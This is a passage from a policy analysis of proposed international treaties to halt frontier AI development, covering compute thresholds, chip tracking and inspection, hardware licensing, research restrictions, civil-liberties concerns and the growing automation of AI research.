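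Limits on training also miss the computing power used after training. Models such as R1 and OpenAI's o-series give better answers when they run for longer, so a developer can make a system more useful without a larger training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge early signs that large training runs are becoming less important. They say their agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but might not be if they adopted it later.

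Lawyers, including Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), have similar doubts about using FLOP to classify models. But a flawed measure can still be useful if little depends on it. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a way to update it. The MIRI draft uses its limit of 10^22 FLOP in roughly this way. If that limit is too low, some harmless projects have to go through inspections. The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a ban, so an error there either blocks useful models or allows a dangerous one. Hooker's objection is therefore much stronger against the ceiling than against the lower limit.

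MIRI agrees with much of this and would rather limit abilities directly. But it argues that nobody can know a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. Developers can estimate the FLOP for a run before they start, and outsiders who monitor the chips can check the figure afterwards. FLOP also correlate with the cost of training and, more loosely, with the model's abilities.

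AI companies predict the results of large training runs from small ones using "scaling laws", which describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as computing power increases. MIRI gives two reasons why these laws cannot set a safe limit today. Nobody has a reliable way to tell from an error score whether a model could, for example, do AI research on its own. The laws also hold only for fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving fast.

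This reply makes a convincing case for some limit on computing, but it does not show that 10^24 FLOP is the right one, and MIRI does not claim that it does. MIRI describes the choice as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement. It also gambles on a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody would check whether a developer was using forbidden new methods.

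During the halt, it might become easier to judge whether a limit of 10^24 operations is safe. If the research restrictions held, algorithms and data would stay roughly constant, as scaling laws require, and the technical body could compare approved runs of different sizes to see what each increase in computing power added. It would still have to work out how error scores relate to dangerous abilities, but it could adjust the limit using evidence that negotiators don't have now.

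## Finding AI chips and checking what they are used for

A limit on training works only if its enforcers know where the AI chips are and what they are running. In the MIRI draft, Article V brings existing chips into declared sites, Article VI tracks new chips from the factory, and Article VII covers checks inside the sites. ControlAI and PauseAI have also suggested monitoring measures, and independent researchers have tested many of the same ideas.

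### Moving existing chips into declared sites

Under Article V, each country has 120 days from the agreement's start to find every covered chip cluster (more than 16 H100-equivalents) on its territory and put it in a site it has declared to the technical body. By then, the country must also submit a register giving the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. It must update the register at least every 90 days.

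Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, a university with 64 H100s would have to report them to its government. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would be moved into larger facilities, so inspectors would watch as a truck took the university's chips to a monitored data centre. The university would still own them, and its researchers would log in remotely, as cloud customers already do. A large data centre could stay where it is, under its present owner, once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment.

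Several smaller rules keep the register accurate. A country must give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and keep them. Read strictly, these rules would slow down ordinary repairs. If 5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed each year, the operator would need about 14 replacements a day, so the technical body would probably have to approve routine repairs in advance.

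The 120-day deadline conflicts with the timetable in the draft's appendix, which gives governments two years to work down from the largest clusters to the smallest. The largest clusters are the easiest to find and could train a forbidden model fastest. The table shows this timetable, with training times that assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Deadline in the appendix | Chance that outsiders find an undeclared site |
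|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Fairly high, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Uncertain |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Low |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Very low |

A country with an unregistered cluster of 50 chips on day 121 would break Article V but comply with the appendix. Negotiators would have to choose between the two. Scher and colleagues see some merit in a staged schedule, because intelligence services need time to improve their searches. They compare this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. But a slower schedule also gives states more time to hide chips.

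Most AI chips are in relatively few large sites, so monitoring these sites would cover most of the world's AI computing power within the first days. But the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, not on their share of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If governments found 99.9% of them, about 20,000 would remain hidden. One owner running those together could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about 14 hours.

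### Searching for chips that nobody declares

Investigators can start with sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could have roughly a million chips at most. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, and the ones it found contain 15% of the chips.

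Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100-equivalents use about 10 megawatts and give off as much heat, so they need cooling towers or chillers that look unusually large for a building of about 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are harder to identify. A site with 1,000 chips can use the type of chiller that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Electricity records have the same limitation, since millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a hundred-chip site.

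The evidence for this boundary is thin. It comes from one open-source program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, and nobody was trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. However, they cannot rule out that owners could hide sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

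These findings roughly match the estimates by Scher and colleagues. They think that sites with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. But the agreement covers clusters more than 600 times smaller than the ones outsiders can reliably find.

A government searching its own territory can find chips much more effectively than a satellite can. It can make owners report their chips, read distributors' sales records, question the technicians who build data centres and send in the police. Scher and colleagues also propose that governments buy chips from owners or offer them cheap electricity at monitored sites. These methods could find as few as 64 chips at a university or start-up, but they would be of little use if the government itself were hiding chips.

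Scher and colleagues expect supply chains to help expose a secret state programme, since it must have got its chips from somewhere. They also count on foreign intelligence and on people inside the programme who might talk. The supply chain argument is reasonable for chips from Nvidia, but weaker if a country makes its own or buys smuggled ones.

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would be easier to enforce because it tolerates larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that its April 2025 edition requires a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s (about a hundred H100s) and sets a strict limit of 10^19 FLOP/s (about ten thousand). The strict limit is roughly where satellites stop being reliable for finding sites. But the plan also allows licensed training runs of up to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, which would let AI get much closer to whatever level is dangerous.

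### Following new chips from the factory

Article VI requires the technical body to track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared site. Tracking covers the main processor and its memory, as well as testing, packaging and assembly into servers. Any factory the technical body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Parties can sell chips to each other by default, but sales of chip-making machines need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join the agreement, build a chip industry and then leave. The two governments could also cap total production to prevent stockpiling for a sudden breakout.

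Tracking production is more practical than searching for existing chips because few companies are involved. Probably only two or three of TSMC's factories run the process used to make most AI chips. The other main companies are TSMC's supplier ASML and the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The last three make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and helps inspectors to recognise one. There is a precedent in the INF Treaty on missiles, which for thirteen years allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of a former missile plant, weigh the larger vehicles leaving it and x-ray some of them.

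Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring of this kind would be enough today, and that governments could halt chip production if monitoring failed. But they judge only the technical side and do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China is developing its own supply chain for AI chips, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and Beijing might see that as a threat to an industry it is trying to protect.

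If no new chips escape monitoring, inspectors have to find the hidden ones only once. Any chips they miss should matter less over time, though this could take longer than the few years after which operators usually replace AI chips. Operators replace chips partly because newer ones are better, and the MIRI draft also restricts research into better chips, so under the agreement an old hidden chip would stay competitive until it wore out.

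### What smuggling shows about tracking

The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which gives some idea of how well tracking works without the cooperation of the buyer's government. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is very large, since a thousand chips can pass the ceiling on training in 12 days.

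Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain how chips end up where export rules forbid them. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many others pass through server builders and distributors to a large number of small resellers around the world. A seller is generally liable for what a reseller later does only if the seller knew, or ignored warning signs, that the chips would go somewhere forbidden. Following the paperwork for every chip would not be feasible, and smugglers can forge documents. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces the export rules, has a small budget and outdated technology.

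In-person inspections are more reliable, but they can also fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers had already shipped the real servers and set out non-working replicas for the inspectors, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers attached. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who meets them, look for tampered labels and test that the machines run.

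China never agreed to the American export rules, but it would have promised to obey the treaty. That would probably reduce private smuggling a great deal, because Chinese and American police would then be looking for the same chips. It would do little to stop a government that signed the treaty and cheated, which is what worries the two main parties most. The Super Micro case also suggests that the technical body's inspectors should test a sample of machines at each site instead of just reading the serial numbers.

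Two newer methods could help within about a year. In one, an auditor asks a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips, which a buyer who has resold them cannot do. The other measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no further away than

300,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km.

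Using several servers in different places can narrow the location further. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective, though nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. Timing does not help much while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and neither method can find a chip that nobody ever recorded.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Article VII lets the technical body choose how to monitor declared sites. The options include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring features inside the chips, reruns of work the operator has declared, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors would mostly look for training at sites that should only be running existing models.

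Training and inference often differ in how much data passes between chips. During training, many chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, whereas inference with 2025 methods needs much less bandwidth. Inspectors could therefore replace fast cables with slow ones, so that the chips could still run a chatbot but could not train a large model. This method could be ready in under a year, but it may not stay useful for long. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and got comparable results. MIRI's governance team published a study of bandwidth limits in July 2026.

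The operator declares the program, the data and the results, and inspectors check this account by rerunning part of the computation on machines they trust. They also need to know that the operator has declared everything, so they estimate the chips' total computing from the site's power use and compare it with the declared work.

Small errors in that comparison matter at a large site. If inspectors could account for 99% of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 1% would equal the work of 1,000 chips, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as network traffic patterns, to rule out a secret training run.

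These checks are hard to do without exposing secrets. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as a way to confirm claims about an AI system without compromising its security or its owner's proprietary information. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also have clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and Article VII allows less intrusive checks on them, such as more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. The exception is probably necessary, because no major power would let foreigners work inside its intelligence data centres. But it would give the technical body the least access to the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

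If the technical body decides it cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This rule makes the system workable before better technology exists, since anybody can check whether a building is drawing power. Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on this rule when they conclude that monitoring at declared sites is technically feasible.

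The draft's voting rules may weaken it, because each Executive Council member has a veto, even over orders that concern its own sites. Article VII also mentions a remote switch for disabling chips, but the Council would need consensus to use it. China could therefore apparently block an order to switch off Chinese chips, and the United States could do the same for American ones. Negotiators could fix this by barring members from voting on orders about their own sites.

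Inspections would need a large staff. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, not all of which contain AI chips. If each needed one American and one Chinese inspector on duty around the clock, and each post took five people to fill, the agreement would need between 3,350 and 13,250 inspectors. The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors and partly makes up for this with equipment, including more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals on nuclear material, so the technical body would want similar equipment quickly.

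Checking inference is harder than spotting training, because inspectors would have to judge what an existing model was being used for. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that it was not obvious that existing AI systems could do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. Models have become much more capable since then, so inspectors might now have to check inference as well as training.

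### Chips that enforce the limits themselves

PauseAI's main contribution to monitoring is a paper that its founder, Joep Meindertsma, wrote with seven people outside the organisation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", eleven mechanisms that would together prevent training runs above a specified size. Most of these come from a report by MIRI's governance team, first published in November 2024, on how states could verify an AI agreement.

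Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their system to taxation. Governments would set the rules, as they do in a tax code. Automatic limits would prevent most violations, much as employers deduct tax before paying wages, and audits would catch the rest. The system differs from the MIRI draft mainly in how much they hope to build into the hardware. The MIRI draft begins with on-site inspectors, while Al Ramiah and colleagues want chips that will not run a forbidden job.

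Offline licensing is the simplest version. A chip counts its own operations and stops, or slows down severely, once it reaches its licensed limit. The owner must then get a new licence from a regulator, which can refuse. Intel already does something similar by selling processors with features that customers unlock later. Manufacturers could add offline licensing to existing chips within about a year by updating their firmware, the basic software built into a chip.

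Licensing alone cannot separate training from ordinary use, however. A company running a chatbot on a thousand H100s at full speed for 30 days would need an allowance of

1,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × (2.6 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is enough for two training runs above the MIRI draft's ceiling. The regulator would still have to find out how the company had used its chips.

A more ambitious device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would count the computing used in a whole training run, so splitting the work among many chips would no longer conceal its size. Each AI chip would share a sealed box with a small supervising processor that monitors everything the chip does. When the chip passed on a result, the supervisor would attach a record of how much computing had gone into it. The finished model would then come with a total covering every chip involved,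 and the supervisors could stop the run before it passed the limit. Nobody has a flexHEG ready to install.

The paper also suggests locking a model's weights so they work only on approved hardware. This would make a model harder to steal or release, but would not stop its developer from misusing it. Other mechanisms track chips by registering them at the factory, recording each change of owner and making cloud companies check their customers. Governments could also set yearly production quotas for chips, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs.

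Almost all of this requires chip makers or owners to cooperate. An owner who wants to avoid a licence can refuse the firmware update, and Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that a well-funded opponent might tamper with it. They only briefly mention satellites and electricity use as ways to find hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that the Pause Button, which Koopmanschap helped to write, includes no way to find hidden chips.

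In the same comparison, *A Narrow Path* includes satellite, aircraft and electricity monitoring, inspectors, a registry of chip locations, checks on cloud customers and a kill switch. It does not track chip production or put monitoring devices on the chips. The MIRI draft covers all of these areas except checks on cloud customers.

### What inspectors could use now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, is the most thorough independent assessment. The team, mainly from RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely separate ways to check an agreement, all of which a cheat would have to defeat. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services), and states could start using these with little preparation.

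The other three methods rely on equipment, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade all of them until research advances substantially. Security features inside the chips could in principle give the most precise information, but both sides would have to trust that the chips' makers had not built in a back door, and insecure chips might need replacing. Network taps could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. Engineers could add some of these to existing data centres, but nobody has worked out how to analyse the results reliably when the operator is trying to deceive inspectors.

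Baker and colleagues are optimistic that states could eventually solve these problems, but they consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, not the small clusters that the MIRI draft also covers. Other research has similar limits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that goes in and out of a whole cluster instead of watching every chip, but explicitly does not cover undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out work in secret data centres. In April 2026, MIRI analysed whether covert distributed training could undermine an international pause.

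The table gives estimates of when the main technical methods could be ready.

| Method | Ready | Estimate by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count and test chips | Now | Avellar and Grunewald | Expensive, and owners may stage a display |
| Satellite search | Now, above about 10 megawatts | Koopmanschap and Barten | Misses small sites |
| Timing a chip's replies | About a year | Avellar and Grunewald | Covers only chips that answer |
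| Licences in existing firmware | Within a year | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Tampering and forged licences |
| Slower links between chips | Under a year | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Some training already needs less traffic |
| On-chip security that can resist a state | Two to five years | Scher and colleagues | Existing chips need refitting or replacing |
| FlexHEGs | Several years | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Still at the design stage |

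Scher and colleagues take their figure of two to five years from a 2024 study and say they know of no significant progress since. They think refitting existing chips would take another one to two years, so remote monitoring that both governments could trust is probably three to seven years away. If the agreement took effect sooner, declared chips would either have inspectors on site all the time or stay switched off. Companies would lose a lot of money on idle chips, which would give them a reason to help develop better methods.

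Governments could start this work before there is a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test methods that an AI agreement would later need. In the first stage of MIRI's timetable, the United States and China track chips and pay for research on verification. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026) describes a monitoring system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. The paper is a working draft for MIRI, and Cankaya asks engineers and policy experts to point out its mistakes. The field is still small, and Cankaya thinks that a shortage of people and the lack of a shared vision are holding the research back.

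## Limits on AI research and on the use of existing models

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training, because counting chips does not stop people from finding ways to do more with each one. It covers research in more detail than ControlAI or PauseAI do. These restrictions raise harder questions about civil liberties than anything else in the draft. They also depend on people doing the research, which was a safer assumption in 2025 than it is now.

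### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but propose them because better algorithms would keep weakening any limit on computing. The draft assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anybody could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. The research ban is partly meant to spare people that surveillance.

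Steady progress would give governments some warning, but a sudden discovery might not, especially one that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference. Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches to AI other than deep learning, the method behind today's models. These would probably need far fewer chips, so the rest of the agreement would hardly affect them. They think there is plenty left to discover, since people learn from much less data than AI models do.

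This is a strong case for a research ban during a decades-long halt. It is much weaker for a halt of a year or so, because governments could lower the chip limit once and accept the remaining risk.

### Banned and controlled research

Article VIII restricts work on better methods for training general AI, ways to train a model across scattered computers, better manufacturing of AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The chip restrictions matter partly because a data centre with efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. The article also allows restrictions on other routes to AI, such as copying the wiring of brains, if they begin to look promising.

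The technical body's Research Controls division sorts restricted work into two classes, controlled and banned. Scientists may continue controlled research if they let the division review it. Nobody may do banned research, and countries must not fund, host, teach or publish it. The ban is this broad because a project could otherwise avoid it by splitting its work across countries, for example if a company in one country hired somebody in another to operate chips in a third.

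The draft does not say which work belongs in which class. Soon after publication, one of its authors told a reader that the team had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII. The team's follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, does not address the question either. In practice, this classification would determine what AI researchers may work on, subject to a veto from Washington or Beijing.

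Under the draft, research on specific applications remains legal if it does not advance general abilities, and work on medical diagnosis, new drugs, climate models and specialised robots is encouraged. But scientists often cannot tell in advance whether an idea will prove useful beyond its original application. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, so an official applying Article VIII that year might well have approved the project.

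Suppose a chemist in Lyon is training a model to predict protein shapes and finds a method that halves the computing needed to train any neural network. Her project is legal, but her result falls under the restrictions. Article IX requires France to have a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries like hers. She would have to report the method, and if the division banned it, she could not publish it or teach it to her students. Another chemist could still make the same discovery a month later. In a follow-up paper, Scher suggests that scientists in sensitive fields register their plans in advance, which would prevent some accidents, though he acknowledges that it is hard to predict where research will lead.

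More narrowly, PauseAI suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms, including those for training models on scattered computers. The limits would also cover "runtime" improvements, which make existing models more capable when they run. PauseAI suggests limits on better hardware too. It would enforce the publication limits with the same methods governments use against illegal pornography.

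The comparison with illegal images is not very convincing, because a moderator can usually recognise such an image by looking at it, but only an expert can judge whether a page of mathematics will make training cheaper. A publication ban would also leave companies free to use what they discover. They already keep many of their best methods secret, so the ban would mainly affect universities and open-source developers. It would slow the spread of dangerous methods to small groups but do little to slow the leading companies.

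### Keeping track of researchers

Under Article IX, every country would have an agency that knows the researchers working near the restricted areas, explains the rules to them and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it. The researcher's own government could sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct. The Research Controls division could also monitor where these people work, and place American and Chinese auditors in former AI companies and other organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from banned research.

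How intrusive this would be depends on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues counted a total of 2,708 contributors named in papers and announcements for six leading models. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Far fewer may be essential. The head of an Amazon research lab said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

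The table shows how the work would grow with wider definitions if each person were interviewed twice a year and each joint team could do 200 interviews a year.

| Group | Size, as estimated by Scher and colleagues | Interview teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Fewer than 10 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | 50 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 700 |
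| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Tens of thousands or more |

Fifty teams would be easy to staff, and even 700 would be possible. Beyond that, inspectors would have to watch companies instead of individuals, as Scher and colleagues suggest for chip makers. But somebody outside all the monitored groups might develop a new approach to AI. Scher and colleagues concede that such a project might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

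A secret project to develop new algorithms could also use too few chips to be detected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the new algorithms in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, about half of which were developed with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half the number at which the MIRI draft requires countries to declare a cluster. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips. Inspectors who review the code of large declared runs could therefore look for unfamiliar methods and block them. That would keep new algorithms out of the biggest data centres, but not out of secret ones.

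The paper lists 28 possible measures, several of them more intrusive than interviews. An AI system could screen all the code at a former AI company and alert inspectors only to suspected violations. Employers could install monitoring software on work computers, or make staff work in secure rooms without their phones. Auditors could be embedded in companies, much as full-time government inspectors have been stationed at American nuclear power stations since 1978. The paper also lists lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they work for screening.

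Scher expects the law itself to do much of the work, since most people obey laws and investors avoid illegal projects. He guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the threefold yearly gain in efficiency would compound over a 20-year halt to

3^(0.1 × 20) = 9

at 10% of the effort, compared with about 3.5 billion at full effort. At the fastest of MIRI's estimates, 60 times a year, the result would still be 3,600. So the research ban could make a long halt far easier to maintain, but the training limit would probably still have to fall. The calculation is crude because a small group can pick the most promising ideas, and so may achieve more than its share. It also counts only human effort.

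### Free speech and scientific freedom

A law against publishing or teaching mathematics would face an immediate challenge in American courts. Senate approval of the treaty would not by itself make the law constitutional, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

Scher and colleagues' main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen with no access to government documents. This "born secret" doctrine shows that a democracy can restrict a whole field of knowledge for decades, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it violates the right to free speech.

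The Supreme Court might have ruled in 1979 on whether the government can block publication of dangerous technical information. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had written without access to secrets. A federal judge blocked publication. Months later a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. Scher and colleagues cite the case to show that the law is unsettled and that somebody has to decide case by case what counts as restricted. The case also shows how hard it is to suppress an idea that outsiders can work out. The article did little harm because building a hydrogen bomb takes plutonium or enriched uranium and a lot of engineering, whereas using a better algorithm might take only a few chips.

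Their other example, cryptography, is even less encouraging. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules until 1996, and has put secrecy orders on hundreds of patents in the field. Programmers spread encryption software anyway, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. AI resembles cryptography more than nuclear physics in that much of the basic knowledge is already public.

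Scientists sometimes accept limits voluntarily. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. But they could carry on with most of their work, and they relaxed many of the rules within a few years as the risks proved smaller than they had feared. The MIRI draft would ask AI researchers to give up the central work of their field, perhaps for decades, and many of them do not believe the danger is real.

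Paying researchers might help enforce limits on AI research. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. If governments paid 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year each, it would cost $2.5 billion a year. The United States and China could afford that, and it would probably be cheaper than monitoring 5,000 unemployed experts.

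These precedents make a limited research ban look possible, though not easy or constitutionally safe. The ban would be most defensible if it covered few methods and organisations. Scher and colleagues say they want it to be narrow outside AI but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad" within the field.

### Surveillance and authoritarian abuse

*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a blog post about an earlier paper from MIRI's governance team, calls the team's approach an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". It argues that chip tracking, kill switches and compulsory limits on algorithms would give governments unprecedented power, and that corrupt officials could abuse such a centralised system. It also warns that these measures might do more harm than the dangers they are meant to prevent.

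Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the agreement, but reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and it might be impossible to remove them. They argue that a halt would give societies time to prepare. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. They suggest safeguards such as shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

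The comparison with a company dictatorship is less persuasive than it seems because it assumes that someone has built a superintelligence that obeys, which MIRI thinks is unlikely with present methods. On MIRI's view, the main reason to accept more surveillance is the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is tiny and doubts that superintelligence is near would be accepting new government powers to prevent something they consider improbable.

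The proposed safeguards also protect some people better than others. A government that sits in on interviews can protect its scientists from foreign officials, but not from the government itself. A state could try to silence a critic who works on machine learning by accusing her of banned research. Articles VIII and IX let researchers ask the division to clarify or move a boundary, but give them no independent court to appeal to. Two fairly easy improvements would be to add such a court and to set an expiry date for the domestic surveillance powers, so that legislators would have to renew them.

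*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the danger more weight than the draft does, naming political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance as major risks. It also notes that some of the measures might turn out to be undesirable on closer study. When MIRI released the draft, it planned a separate post on authoritarianism, but the team's MIRI blog did not list one as of 9 September 2026.

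### Models that do AI research

The draft would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption, made in August 2025, that running them would probably not bring superintelligence much closer. Scher and colleagues wrote that a halt would have to control inference as well as training once AI could "substantially automate AI development itself".

AI companies now say they have partly automated AI research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. The same month, Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

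Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even taken at face value, 26% of the work is not a 26% contribution to progress. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35.

The real gain would be smaller, because Claude's share of the work also takes time and people have to check it. Researchers also wait for experiments to run, and faster thinking does not give them more chips.

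A self-sustaining loop would require much more. AI systems would have to do nearly all the research, including choosing which questions to pursue, and each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Some evidence suggests this is not happening yet. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Epoch AI's index of overall ability has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no obvious jump in 2026.

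This evidence is reassuring about the present but is a weaker guide to the next few years. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two cases. The index would also lag, because the models released in September 2026 came from research that people and AI systems did months earlier. IFP, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 report. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less understanding of how much such automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be.

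A halt would prevent companies from turning new algorithms into large new models, breaking the loop at its most visible point. But it would also remove most human researchers, so the AI systems still in legal use might become the main source of new ideas. In that case, Scher's estimate that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% would be far too low.

Hidden projects would benefit most from using existing models. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, produced about 14,800 tokens a second when running its models. Sixteen chips could produce roughly 30,000, enough for about 600 copies of a model each writing 50 tokens a second. DeepSeek got this speed by spreading the work over many servers, so a small cluster would probably run fewer copies. Even a hundred copies would greatly help a secret project with ten human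 researchers, if the model were good enough. The owner would not have to declare the chips, and could use any model whose weights were public or stolen.

A developer can also make a model more capable by running it for longer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) studied this in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, for a fellowship with MIRI's governance team. On a set of hard science questions, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed about 1.6 million tokens to match the performance of models with ten times the training compute using 111,300 tokens. That is 14 times as many tokens, though he gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. The gains from running a model longer eventually level off, and larger models benefit more on harder tasks. He concludes that limits on training still work, but that negotiators should account for the ability gained from longer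 running when they set them.

He is more worried about developers who run a model for a long time to produce excellent answers, train a new model of similar size on those answers, and then repeat the process. He cannot tell from public data whether companies do this successfully. But he estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests falls by a factor of about 73 each year, so the method is rapidly getting cheaper.

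### What limits on inference would involve

A halt signed in late 2026 would probably need some control over inference. The evidence no longer supports the draft's assumption that today's models could contribute little to reaching superintelligence, though it does not show that they could reach it by themselves. The draft would also leave in use every model available when the treaty takes effect, and those will be stronger than today's. MIRI wants to stop well before the danger point because nobody knows where it is, so waiting for proof of a self-improvement loop before restricting inference would be inconsistent.

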